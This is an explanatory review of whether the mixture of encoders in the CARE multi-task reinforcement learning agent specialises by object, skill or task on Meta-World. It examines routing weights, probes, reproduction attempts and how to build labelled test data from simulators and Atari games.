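# Object and task specialisation in the encoders of reinforcement learning agents, and how far it makes them interpretable

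## What an encoder does, and three things "specialised" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of sensor readings, and picks an action. Its surroundings change in response, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward.

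An action can lead to reward long after the agent takes it, so most agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. The measure of future reward is the return, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the average return that the policy earns from there on.

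In modern agents the policy and the value function are neural networks. The encoder $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an observation $o$ into a vector of numbers, the representation $x = \phi(o)$, from which the remaining layers compute actions or values. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate its purpose with a self-driving car. A good encoder keeps the positions and speeds of other vehicles, which matter for driving, and drops the colour of the buildings, which does not.

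How much an encoder has to compute depends on the observation. In the usual layout for images, described in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the encoder is a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture to pick up local patterns, and dense layers follow it. The agent in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses four convolutional layers to encode images and a plain three-layer network to encode lists of numbers. The difference matters for interpretation because no single pixel holds the position of a drawer, so an encoder that outputs this position from an image has computed it. A list of coordinates already contains the position, and the encoder need only pass it on. Training does not label the entries of the representation in either case, so nobody can tell by looking what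 the seventeenth number, for example, stands for.

Many studies of agents with several encoders use Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. The tasks are designed so that the same reaching, pushing and grasping recur with different objects (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-World*). Researchers train on all 50 tasks (MT50) or on a set of ten (MT10): reach, push, pick and place, open door, open drawer, close drawer, press button, insert peg, open window and open box. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one for its fingers. An observation is 39 numbers: the position and opening of the gripper and the position and orientation of up to two objects, all for the current and previous steps, plus the position of the goal (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). An episode typically counts as a success if the object ends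 up within a few centimetres of its goal, and the usual score is the success rate averaged over tasks. Scores from different papers often can't be compared, because the benchmark has had two sets of reward functions. When McLean and colleagues trained the same method on MT10 with each set, it reached 61.4% with the older one and 83.2% with the newer.

### Many tasks, one network

Multi-task reinforcement learning trains a single policy on several tasks at once, in the hope that what the agent learns about grasping in one task will help it in the next. Besides the observation, the policy receives a context that identifies the task. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the maintainers' guide to Meta-World, prescribes a vector with a one in the place of the current task and zeros elsewhere. A written task description can serve instead. In the original Meta-World experiments, existing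 algorithms could learn each task on its own, but the best multi-task agent reached a success rate of only 68.3% on the 10 tasks of MT10 and 38.5% on the 50 tasks of MT50.

Part of the trouble is that tasks interfere with one another. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps. Each task has a gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest, and each step moves the shared parameters in the opposite direction to the sum of these gradients. Two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. According to *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an update that improves one task then degrades the other.

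Conflict alone need not do lasting damage, however. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the error surface curves sharply. A two-parameter example shows why length matters. Suppose task A has the gradient (−8, 1) and task B has the gradient (1, 1). Their sum is (−7, 2), and a small step against it lowers A's error at a rate of 58 while raising B's at a rate of 5. If the two gradients were equally long, a small step against their sum could not raise either error, whatever the angle between them. With sharp curvature, A's error falls by less than these rates imply and B's rises by more. *DaCe-DT* (October 2026) still calls conflicting gradients a persistent challenge.

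*Gradient Surgery* offers one remedy, which is to cut out of each gradient the component that points against another task's. Another is to let the tasks share less of the network. Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, took this second route with CARE, the best-known agent whose encoders are supposed to specialise. It has a mixture of encoders: several encoders read the same observation, encoder $j$ produces a representation $z_j$, and the agent combines them into

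$$z = \sum_j a_j z_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

The number $a_j$ is the routing weight of encoder $j$. With three encoders and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined representation is 0.7 times the first vector plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. The policy receives only this combination (in CARE, together with the context). A mixture could also reduce interference, because the training signal flows back through the same sum. A task that gives an encoder a weight of 0.05 passes it only a twentieth of the signal at $z$. Drawer tasks and door tasks can then shape different encoders, if their weights come to differ.

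An encoder with a large weight can still contribute little, because encoder $j$ adds $a_j z_j$ to the blend and $z_j$ may be tiny. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, met this problem in language models built from experts, the general name for a mixture's parallel sub-networks. A selected expert can output a vector near zero, so they ranked examples by the weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output. Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, avoid the problem by forcing the encoders' outputs to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. They did this because, in their view, nothing in CARE guarantees that its encoders learn different things.

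A high success rate does not show whether they do. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) notes that the gains credited to mixtures might come from good specialisation or from the network being easier to train.

### Routing, content and use

Suppose somebody reports that encoder 2 of such an agent "specialises in drawers". This could be a claim about routing, that encoder 2 gets a high weight on drawer tasks. A log of the weights is enough to check this. It could be a claim about content, that the encoder's output $z_2$ carries the drawer's position. Checking this requires analysing $z_2$, for example by training a small model, called a probe, to read the position from it. Or it could be a claim about use, that the agent's behaviour on drawers depends on encoder 2 and would get worse without it. Checking this requires an intervention, such as setting $z_2$ to zero and running the agent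 again.

These three senses of "specialised" describe different facts, as a hypothetical agent shows. The agent has three encoders, takes lists of coordinates as input, and opens and closes a drawer and a door with 95% success.

| | Weight on drawer tasks | Weight on door tasks | Drawer position readable from output | Drawer success with this encoder off | Door success with this encoder off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
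| Encoder 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | no | 5% | 95% |
| Encoder 2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | no | 95% | 95% |
| Encoder 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | yes | 95% | 5% |

Encoder 2 is a drawer specialist only in its routing. It gets a weight of 0.65 on drawer tasks, but its output on them is close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing and switching it off has no effect.

The drawer's position is in encoder 3, which works for the door. To open a door the agent needs the coordinates of the door, and encoder 3 passes these on from the slots of the observation reserved for the first object. In a drawer task the same slots hold the coordinates of the drawer, and encoder 3 passes those on too. A probe would find them with ease, although drawer behaviour does not depend on them. (Sodhani and colleagues point out that Meta-World's observations really do work this way: the same entries mean different things in different tasks.)

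Encoder 1 is the one encoder the agent needs for the drawer tasks, yet it has the same weight on every task and its output doesn't contain the drawer's position. It encodes the gripper's position. The cabinet is in the same place in every episode, so the agent can open the drawer with a fixed pulling motion and only needs to track its gripper. The agent can still do the door tasks without encoder 1 because encoder 3 also supplies the gripper's position there. On drawer tasks, encoder 3 has too little weight to replace encoder 1.

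The fixed cabinet is a realistic assumption. The Farama Foundation's guide describes MT10 as a test with fixed object and goal positions, and an agent trained that way may never need to find the drawer. McLean and colleagues, however, ran each task with 50 different goal locations.

Trained networks show similar gaps. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained mixtures of experts on photographs and compared what the router sent to each expert with what the expert encoded. The router sent mostly living things to some experts and mostly lifeless things to others. But when the researchers bypassed the router and ran all test images through every expert of a four-expert model, the experts' outputs separated pairs of categories about equally well, including categories that the router mostly sent elsewhere. One expert seemed to respond to deer, but on a broader set of photographs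 it responded to grainy texture. These results are evidence that an expert's routing can fail to match what it encodes, but the networks never acted or received a reward, so it remains open how often this happens in agents.

The evidence on routing and use comes from robots. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and use a router to pick among experts. They asked whether the experts really differed or were near-copies that only looked different because the router always used them at different moments. They overrode the router and put different experts in charge at the same point of an episode. One moved the arm away from a mug, while two others grasped it. The choice of expert therefore changed behaviour, though two experts shared a skill that a routing chart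 might have assigned to one. The published comparison covers two such moments, and these experts produce actions where an encoder produces a representation, but the same reasoning applies to encoders.

### Objects, skills and tasks

The word "specialised" also leaves open what an encoder specialises in. Sodhani and colleagues give the example of three tasks, "open a door", "open a drawer" and "close a drawer", whose encoders could divide the work by object (door, drawer) or by skill (open, close). An encoder specialised in the drawer would get a high routing weight on both drawer tasks and a low one on the door task. One specialised in opening would get a high weight on both opening tasks and a low one on "close a drawer". An encoder could also specialise in a single task, such as "open a drawer". This task specialisation is the least interesting of the three for interpretability, because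 the agent has then only separated the tasks without finding anything they have in common.

One network can contain both reusable and single-task experts. In the robot policies of Shah and colleagues, two experts each accounted for 35–45% of the router's selections on five tasks and almost none on the others. Another accounted for 67% on a single task and was almost never selected on the rest.

"Skill" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean the verb in a task's name, which may cover quite different movements. In the Farama Foundation's *Task Descriptions*, for example, the robot pushes a puck to a goal, a button on a coffee machine, and a box with a stick. "Skill" can also mean a phase within an episode, such as approaching or letting go. *Di-BM* (2026) reports robot experts that specialise by phase. Across several tasks, one expert dominates when the gripper first moves towards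 an object and again when it retracts at the end. Routing weights can reveal such a pattern only if they can change during an episode. CARE's can, because it computes them from the context and the encoders' current outputs. Hendawy and colleagues compute theirs from the task information alone, so the weights stay constant throughout an episode and cannot reveal phases.

Besides objects, skills and tasks, an encoder might specialise in physical properties, which Hendawy and colleagues include among the things that tasks may share. In Meta-World the drawer moves on a sliding joint and the door on a hinge, so what looks like a drawer encoder may serve sliding objects in general.

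The choice of tasks determines which of these readings can be distinguished. MT10 has tasks for opening and closing a drawer but only one door task, so an encoder used only for "open door" fits object specialisation and task specialisation equally well. The task list also differs between papers. Sodhani and colleagues list "close window" as the tenth task where the original paper has "open box", so the window appears in two tasks in their version and one in the original.

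## The claim to be tested: CARE and its mixture of encoders

In 2021, Sodhani and colleagues claimed that CARE beat earlier multi-task agents on Meta-World and that people can interpret what it learns. They list among their contributions "a mixture of interpretable encoders which encodes task and object-specific information", which is a claim about what the encoders represent. They also expect the task description to route each task to the encoders that suit it.

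CARE starts from the fact that Meta-World tasks use the same slots of the observation for different objects. It assumes a universal state that contains every object in the family of tasks, and each task shows the agent only the relevant part. Objects behave the same way in every task, so a drawer slides the same way whether the agent has to open it or close it. This setting is called a block contextual Markov decision process. Each context $c$ fixes a reward function, a transition function, and the visible part of the state, written together as $\mathcal{M}'(c) = \{R^c, T^c, S^c\}$.

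CARE is meant to rebuild the universal state from these partial views. This would normally require labels listing the objects in each task, but CARE uses only a one-line description of the task, such as "Open a drawer".

### From the description to the action

At each time step, the printed algorithm goes through five operations.

1. RoBERTa, a language model with a general training in English text, turns the task description into 768 numbers. Its parameters stay frozen. A small trainable network compresses the 768 numbers into the context vector $u$.
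2. Each of the $k$ encoders reads the state $s$ and outputs a representation $z_j = E_j(s)$. The agent has 6 encoders on MT10 and 10 on MT50.
3. The agent takes the dot product of each $z_j$ with $u$, and a softmax turns the results into routing weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(z_j \cdot u)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp(z_i \cdot u)}$$

4. It forms the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j z_j$ and passes this through another small network, which the running text of the paper leaves out.
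5. It appends the result to $u$ and hands the longer vector to the policy.

As a simple example, suppose that drawer tasks have the context (1, 0) and door tasks (0, 1), and that encoder 1 outputs (2, 0) and encoder 2 outputs (0, 2). On a drawer task, the dot products of the context with the two outputs are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. On a door task, the weights are reversed. An encoder's output therefore both carries information to the policy and determines how much weight the encoder gets.

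In operation 3, training treats $u$ as a constant (a stop-gradient). Its value still goes forward, but no training signal comes back through it. The context network therefore learns only from the copy of $u$ that goes straight to the policy, and only the encoders can adapt to make the routing work.

All of CARE's components are trained with the losses of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. None of these losses has a term for objects or skills, or rewards the encoders for differing from one another. If the encoders divide up the work, they do so because it helps the agent earn reward.

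The published code computes the routing weights differently. In Facebook's *Source code for mtrl.agent.components.moe_layer*, a separate small network turns the task's encoding into one score per encoder, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Neither step uses the encoders' outputs. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Somerville Roberts and Di, 2023), which builds on this code, also describes CARE's attention scores as depending only on the task. It is unclear which version produced the published results.

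Only the printed rule lets the weights change between steps, so only under that rule could the routing show phases of an episode. Under the coded rule, each task's weights stay fixed, so a table of ten tasks by six encoders can record the complete routing of a trained MT10 agent.

The context has equally few values. According to Facebook's *Source code for mtrl.agent.components.task_encoder*, the program looks up a stored embedding by the task's number and sends it through the trainable layers. On MT10 the agent meets ten descriptions, so it could treat them as ten arbitrary labels. Unlike plain task numbers, though, the descriptions give similar tasks similar labels from the start.

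### What the scores say about the mixture

Sodhani and colleagues trained each agent ten times with different random seeds, for 2 million steps per task. CARE reached a success rate of 0.84 on MT10. Plain multi-task SAC reached 0.49, and ten agents, one for each task, averaged 0.90.

CARE's lead was significant (Welch's t-test, 5% level) over three simpler versions of multi-task SAC and over gradient surgery (0.72). It was not significant over Soft Modularization (0.73), which routes each task through a network of shared modules, or over FiLM (0.75), which has a single encoder and uses the context to rescale and shift its layers.

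To learn what the mixture contributes, one has to compare CARE with versions of itself.

| Agent on MT10 | Success rate ± standard error | CARE's lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, 6 encoders | 0.84 ± 0.051 | |
| Hand-written mapping from tasks to encoders | 0.80 ± 0.037 | no |
| One encoder, with task descriptions | 0.79 ± 0.041 | no |
| CARE, 2 encoders | 0.76 ± 0.043 | no |
| Mixture of encoders, without task descriptions | 0.74 ± 0.043 | no |
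| CARE, 10 encoders | 0.71 ± 0.029 | yes |

Only the drop to 0.71 with ten encoders is significant. Two of these comparisons were repeated on MT50, where CARE scored 0.54, the mixture without descriptions 0.44 and the single encoder with descriptions 0.48. Only CARE's lead over the mixture without descriptions is significant, so the evidence that the descriptions help is fairly good, at least on MT50. CARE does not significantly beat the single encoder with descriptions on either benchmark. It does significantly beat FiLM on MT50, by 0.54 to 0.40, but FiLM also feeds the context into the network differently, so that gap can't be put down to the number of encoders.

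Ten seeds are too few to tell whether the extra encoders help. Going by the published standard errors, the 5-point gap on MT10 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 19.

The scores are also less fine-grained than they look. Each is the highest average reached at any point in training. Sodhani and colleagues warn that this favours frequent testing. When they evaluated CARE every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.87. They ran five test episodes per task in each evaluation. Lan, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Contrastive Modules with Temporal Attention for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that the five are identical, because the original MT10 starts each task from one fixed position and the trained policy acts deterministically during tests. If so, 0.84 means 84 successes among 100 pairs of task and seed,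 and CARE has five more successes than the single encoder.

In another set of runs, the agent had ten encoders but could use only those with the highest weights at each step. With eight, six and four active encoders it scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.69, about the same as with all ten, but with two it scored only 0.55. If a task like "open a drawer" needed one encoder for opening and one for drawers, two should have been enough. The drop is weak evidence against such a split, though, because using only two encoders may simply make training harder.

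### A division of labour written by hand

The CARE paper also describes an agent whose encoders have assigned meanings. Recurring skills and objects were picked out by reading the ten task descriptions, and each was given an encoder.

| Encoder | Assigned skill or object | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | close | close drawer, close window |
| 2 | open | open door, open drawer, open window |
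| 3 | push | push, open door, open drawer, open window |
| 4 | any other skill | reach, pick and place, press button, insert peg |
| 5 | drawer | open drawer, close drawer |
| 6 | goal | reach, push, pick and place, insert peg |
| 7 | puck | push, pick and place |
| 8 | window | open window, close window |
| 9 | any other object | open door, press button, insert peg |

In the published code, the agent uses every encoder whose keywords occur in the task's description and averages their outputs with equal weight. For "open drawer", it averages the outputs of encoders 2, 3 and 5.

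The division is untidy even when done by hand. The door, the button and the peg share a leftover encoder, so the agent has no encoder for the door alone. The "push" row also doesn't match the task descriptions. It omits closing the drawer and closing the window, whose descriptions contain the word "push", and includes opening the door and opening the drawer, whose descriptions don't.

This agent scored 0.80. Sodhani and colleagues take the result as confirmation that assigning concepts to encoders improves performance, and say that it "lends credibility" to the idea that CARE learns encoders for objects and skills by itself. The first conclusion is shaky because a single encoder with descriptions scored 0.79. The second does not follow from the experiment. The hand-made division shows that an agent can work well with such encoders, but not that training finds them, since quite different divisions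 might work just as well. CARE also could not have found this particular division on MT10, because it had six encoders there and the mapping needs nine.

### The evidence that the encoders are interpretable

Where the paper turns to interpretation, it relies on similarity plots. For every pair of MT10 tasks the authors compute the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They do this for three sets of vectors:

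- RoBERTa's embeddings of the ten descriptions, before any training on the tasks
- the context vectors of a trained CARE agent with six encoders
- the context vectors of a CARE agent trained without descriptions

The first two plots look alike. In both, pushing the puck and picking it up have similar vectors, as do tasks that share the word "open" or the drawer. In the third plot, only fainter similarities remain. The paper concludes that the descriptions help the agent infer which tasks resemble each other, and that the result "shows the interpretability of the CARE representation".

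The plots support the first conclusion but not the second as far as the encoders are concerned, because they contain no encoder outputs. The context vector depends only on the task description, so anyone with a trained agent could draw the second plot without running any encoder. An agent with six identical encoders could produce the same plot. Because of the stop-gradient, training also doesn't adjust the context vectors for choosing between encoders.

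Training may not have created the pattern either, because it is already present in RoBERTa's embeddings and a small network tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. A useful control would have been the same plot for the agent with descriptions but only one encoder. If its context vectors showed the same structure, that structure would not depend on the mixture.

The paper has one experiment that could have revealed, from the agents' behaviour alone, a division of the encoders into objects and skills. The authors trained agents on eight of the ten tasks and tested them on the other two, opening the drawer and opening the window. The training tasks included closing the drawer, closing the window and opening the door, so an agent with separate encoders for "open" and "drawer" might combine them to open the drawer without having practised it. The success rate was 0.30 for CARE, 0.20 for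 FiLM, 0.10 for Soft Modularization and 0.05 for gradient surgery. Only CARE's lead over gradient surgery is significant, and the authors concede that gradient surgery and Soft Modularization have no means of handling an unseen task. FiLM is the more informative comparison because it receives the task descriptions but has no mixture of encoders, and CARE's lead over it is too small to show that the mixture helped.

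Sodhani and colleagues don't test directly whether CARE's encoders specialise in routing, content or use. They report no routing weights from a trained agent, train no probes on the encoders' outputs, and don't switch off an encoder in a finished agent to see which tasks it then does worse on. The runs with two to eight active encoders aren't such a test, because they impose that limit during training as well.

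The CARE paper is about performance, with interpretability as a side benefit, and much of its wording is careful. It says that the encoders "could specialize" to skills and objects, and it describes the mixture as a softer push in that direction than methods that detect objects explicitly. This was a deliberate trade, since those methods need information about which objects are present and CARE doesn't. The phrase "CARE representation" may also refer to everything the policy receives, including the context vector, which the plots do make easier to understand. The stronger wording is in the list of contributions, where the paper calls the encoders themselves interpretable. The abstract says only that task descriptions can help an agent to learn interpretable representations.

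### What could an "object encoder" be?

If someone ran the missing tests and found that one encoder serves the drawer tasks, the information about drawers that it could represent would depend on its input.

In the version of Meta-World that CARE used, a state consists of 12 numbers. Somerville Roberts and Di list them as the position of the gripper, the positions of one or two objects, and the position of the goal, with three coordinates each. Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy of the environment library's documentation with a printed example from MT10. Rounded, it reads:

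- gripper: (−0.03, 0.51, 0.24)
- first object: (−0.07, 0.62, 0.01)
- second object: (0, 0, 0), as there is none
- goal: (0.04, 0.90, 0.01)

The task's number comes separately, under a different name. In Facebook's *Source code for mtrl.agent.components.encoder*, the encoders receive only the 12 numbers, with no task identifier, and the network that sets the routing weights receives only the task information.

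An encoder therefore cannot tell directly whether an object is a drawer or a puck. The state can be written as $s = (g, p, q, t)$, for the gripper, first object, second object and target. In a drawer task, $p$ is the position of the drawer's handle, and in a pushing task, it is the position of the puck. If two tasks produce the same 12 numbers, every encoder $E_j$ gives the same output $E_j(s)$ for both. That leaves two possible meanings for "drawer encoder".

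The claim could mean that an encoder recognises the drawer by its position. In the original MT10, positions are fixed, so the goal coordinates $t$ never change within a task and identify it almost as well as a task number would. An encoder can learn to respond distinctively whenever $t$ has the drawer task's value, but it has then learned to recognise a place, and moving the cabinet could break it. Varying the positions makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because the ranges of positions can still differ between tasks. A window handle, for example, is never flat on the table as a puck is.

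Alternatively, the encoder computes something that happens to be useful for drawers. A drawer moves along a straight line, so a useful quantity is how far the handle still has to go along that line, which is one coordinate of $t - p$. Given a puck, the same encoder would compute the same difference for the puck. Nothing inside the encoder refers to drawers, and the information that the object is a drawer stays in the task description and the routing weights. It counts as the drawer encoder because the routing gives it a high weight on drawer tasks, and most of its training signal therefore comes from them.

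This second kind of encoder is close to what the paper's idea of a universal state requires. Different encoders process the same three slots depending on the task, so drawer positions and puck positions could end up in different parts of the representation. But CARE adds the encoders' outputs instead of concatenating them. The drawer and the puck are represented separately only if the encoders learn to use different directions of the same vector, and nothing in the training forces them to.

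In the hand-written mapping, an encoder's meaning is just as external. The puck encoder and the drawer encoder start out as the same kind of network reading the same slots, and they come to differ only through the tasks that use them. The name "drawer encoder" is reasonable as a description of the encoder's place in the whole agent, but misleading if it suggests that the encoder could locate a drawer in a scene by itself. An encoder that reads camera images could in principle do that, because a drawer and a puck look different.

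### Attempts to reproduce the results

The performance claim has a mixed record. Somerville Roberts and Di ran the published code on the same version of Meta-World and could not reach the published scores, even when they averaged over 10 or 20 seeds. They call this a known issue. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / facebookresearch/mtrl issues and pull requests* lists problems users reported with the code, including "Can't reproduce the results of the paper" and "Impossible to reproduce results of the paper". Both were still open when the listing was made, and Somerville Roberts filed the second.

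Two other groups have published scores for both CARE and plain multi-task SAC. Each figure below is the best average reached during training on MT10.

| Who ran it | Steps per task | Seeds | CARE | Plain multi-task SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodhani and colleagues | 2 million | 10 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Somerville Roberts and Di | 1 million | 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Lan and colleagues | 2.4 million | 8 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
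| Arora (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* | 2 million | 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

In the two less favourable reruns, CARE's score fell by 9 and 16 points and the plain agent's rose by 20 and 25. Most of the change in the gap therefore came from the plain agent's higher scores. After a million steps, Somerville Roberts and Di reported scores of 0.648 ± 0.060 for CARE and 0.706 ± 0.050 for the plain agent, a difference well within the noise of four seeds.

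Their runs used four encoders instead of the paper's six and stopped at half the original training length. A run log, Weights & Biases' *CARE* (2023), confirms both settings. They also call their tasks goal-conditioned, and describe this version as harder than the one with fixed goals. The shorter training is only a limited explanation for their results, because Sodhani and colleagues had CARE at 0.66 and the plain agent at 0.38 after only 500,000 steps.

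Lan and colleagues kept the six encoders and the same Meta-World version but used somewhat larger policy networks. CARE beat the plain agent in every setting, though only modestly when positions were fixed. In that setting, its best score on MT50 was 57.5%, slightly above the original 54%, while the plain agent reached 52.5%, compared with the original 36%. CARE's advantage was larger when they trained on 50 different sets of positions per task, with scores of 48.5% against 31.5% on MT50. On MT10 with varied positions, however, a plain agent given a simple task number scored 68.75% and CARE 67.5%, so the descriptions and the mixture together gave no benefit there.

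Arora's figures for CARE and the plain agent match those in the original paper almost exactly. Arora followed the original evaluation procedure and reports tuning every method with the same budget. The disagreement among the four papers is therefore unresolved, and it is about the baseline at least as much as CARE.

This weakens the indirect argument that CARE must have found a good division of labour because it performs so well. It doesn't show that the encoders fail to specialise, since an agent with mediocre scores can still have an encoder that specialises in drawers. It also makes the encoders harder to inspect, because an agent that researchers train themselves may differ from the one in the paper.

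### How later papers repeat the claim

Arora treats the division into objects and skills as established. The paper introduces LEXPOL, which moves the mixture from the encoders to the policies. Several policies read the same state and each proposes an action, then the agent blends the actions using weights computed from the task description. To distinguish LEXPOL from CARE, Arora writes that CARE "factorizes the state into object-specific and skill-specific information". Elsewhere Arora describes the parts as "object-specific and state-specific", and in a third place as only object-specific. Arora did not examine CARE's encoders, and the CARE paper has no result that would show which of the three descriptions is correct.

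Arora also combined the two methods, placing a mixture of encoders before a mixture of policies. The hybrid reached a success rate of 0.90 on MT10, against 0.86 for LEXPOL and 0.82 for CARE, though LEXPOL's lead over CARE is not statistically significant. Arora attributes the hybrid's gain to breaking up both the state and the task, but it could also arise if the larger network were simply easier to train. The paper leaves the interaction between the two mixtures to future work.

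Unlike CARE, LEXPOL has had its routing checked. Arora used a T-shaped maze with a red goal at one end and a blue goal at the other, and trained one policy for each goal. Arora then froze both policies and let the agent learn only how to blend them for a new task, "go to the red goal, then the blue goal". A map of the maze shows which policy dominates at each position, and by how much. The map looked similar when Arora trained the policies and the blending together from the start, which suggests that two recognisable skills had emerged.

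This result is puzzling because the weights in the printed algorithm depend only on the task description, so they should be the same at every position in the maze. Either the maze agent computed its weights in some other way, or the map shows something other than the weights. With only two goals and two policies, a division into "go red" and "go blue" could equally be a division by task or by skill.

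Lan and colleagues take the opposite view of mixtures like CARE. They argue that splitting a network into modules is superficial unless something forces the modules to differ, because several may learn the same function. They train their own agent with an added term that pushes the encoders' outputs apart. In two-dimensional plots of the six encoders' outputs, the points from different encoders were mixed together without this term and formed more distinct groups with it.

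That experiment is the closest any of these papers comes to examining CARE's encoders, but the evidence is indirect. The plot shows the paper's own agent, whose routing also takes into account the recent history of the episode, and a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional vectors can hide real differences. When the same term was added to CARE itself, on MT10 with varied positions, its best success rate rose from 67.5% to 71.25%. That gain would be consistent with CARE's encoders having overlapped before, but the paper includes no plot of them with or without the term.

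## Preparing the test: labels, data and tasks that separate objects from skills

To test whether an encoder specialises in drawers, we need labels showing where the drawer is in each observation, observations in which it moves, and tasks that vary the drawer separately from what the agent does to it. Without these, we can't interpret the results from routing weights, probes or interventions.

### Where the labels come from

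A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so its labels contain no measurement error, but they can still be matched to the wrong object. Meta-World puts drawers and pucks in the same slots of the observation, so a drawer label needs the task's name as well as the coordinates. McLean and colleagues document that when there is no second object, its slots contain zeros. An analysis that doesn't account for this will place a nonexistent object at the origin of the coordinate system.

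Agents that take images as input often learn on Atari 2600 games, where labels have to come from the console's 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) read the disassembled code of 22 games to find which bytes store variables such as positions and scores. They discarded variables that hardly change, since a constant guess would get those right.

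However, a byte does not always give an object's position on the screen. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCAtari* that games add offsets when they draw objects, and that Kangaroo stores the player's height as a category. They also found gaps in the earlier labels, which leave out the divers the player has to rescue in Seaquest. A test using those labels would miss an encoder that specialised in divers.

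OCAtari turns memory into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. It also has a second method, which finds objects in the picture by their colour and usual location. The two methods err in different ways:

- The memory method can list objects that nobody can see. In Yars' Revenge it reports shields that the game has made invisible.
- The picture method misses objects that blink or overlap, and can mistake the particles of an explosion for an object.
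- The memory method leaves out fixed scenery such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, because the console's memory doesn't contain it.

Delfosse and colleagues compared the methods on 500 frames per game and agent, counting a detection as correct if the two methods' positions for the object differed by no more than 5 pixels. On frames from a trained agent, the picture method confirmed an average of 89% of the objects listed from memory, and the memory method listed 92% of those found in the picture. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the picture method confirmed only 72% of the objects listed from memory, partly because it misses ghosts when they blink, even though the memory method locates them correctly.

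Which labels are better depends on the encoder. A single frame doesn't show where a hidden ghost is, so it is fairer to test a single-frame encoder on visible objects only. An encoder that receives several frames, or has a memory, might keep track of the ghost, and the memory labels can show whether it does.

Where no game memory or simulator exists, as with a real camera, labels have to come from a trained object detector, and they can be poor. On seven Atari games, SPACE and SPOC, two detectors that learn without labels, reached average F1 scores (which combine missed and false detections) of 31% and 77%, compared with 94% for OCAtari's memory method. *JAXtari* (2026) avoids detection by using games rewritten by hand, whose internal state lists positions and velocities. This suits agents trained on the rewritten games, but an agent trained on the originals may behave a little differently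 in them.

### Which frames to use

Trained and random agents encounter different parts of a game. In the frames that Delfosse and colleagues collected from Riverraid, enemy jets appeared only when the trained agent played. In Private Eye, doves appeared only when the random agent played. Label quality also differs between agents. In Seaquest, the picture method confirmed 98% of the "enemy" objects read from the game's memory in the random agent's frames, but only 58% in the trained agent's. For their own dataset, they took 30% of the games from a random agent and 70% from a trained one.

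Papers disagree about whether random actions produce varied data. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a random policy to visit a wider range of states, and describes trained controllers as visiting a narrower region. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rates data from random actions as low in diversity, and data from an agent that seeks out what it can't yet predict as high. The kind of randomness may explain the disagreement. The first policy's random actions change smoothly, which can carry a robot a long way, whereas the second draws each action independently, so many of them cancel out, though neither policy would often open a drawer in Meta-World.

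Claims about routing and use concern what the agent does, so its own episodes are the natural data for testing them. For claims about content, those episodes can be misleading. A competent robot has its gripper on the drawer handle for much of the episode, so the gripper's position predicts the handle's, and a probe could decode the handle's position from an encoder that represents only the gripper. Mixing in random actions weakens this correlation, and Anand and colleagues had their trained agent take a random action in 20% of steps. In a simulator, one can also place the gripper and the handle independently, but this creates situations that the agent would never meet.

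Using each agent's own episodes also gives every agent a different test set, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses such data only to compare each model with itself. The encoders of one agent all read the same frames, so they can safely be compared with each other.

The frames then have to be divided into a training set, used to fit the probe, and a test set. Splitting them at random is a mistake, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If 80% of frames go into the training set at random, there is a 96% chance ($1 - 0.2^2$) that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set. The probe can then score well by memorising the neighbour. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates between the two sets, which deals with identical frames but not with nearly identical ones. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other is safer.

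Even that fails on the original MT10 if, as Lan and colleagues argue, fixed positions make all test episodes of a task identical. The positions have to vary, and the test set should contain positions the probe has never seen. McLean and colleagues use 50 goal locations per task, so one could fit the probe on 40 and test it on the other 10.

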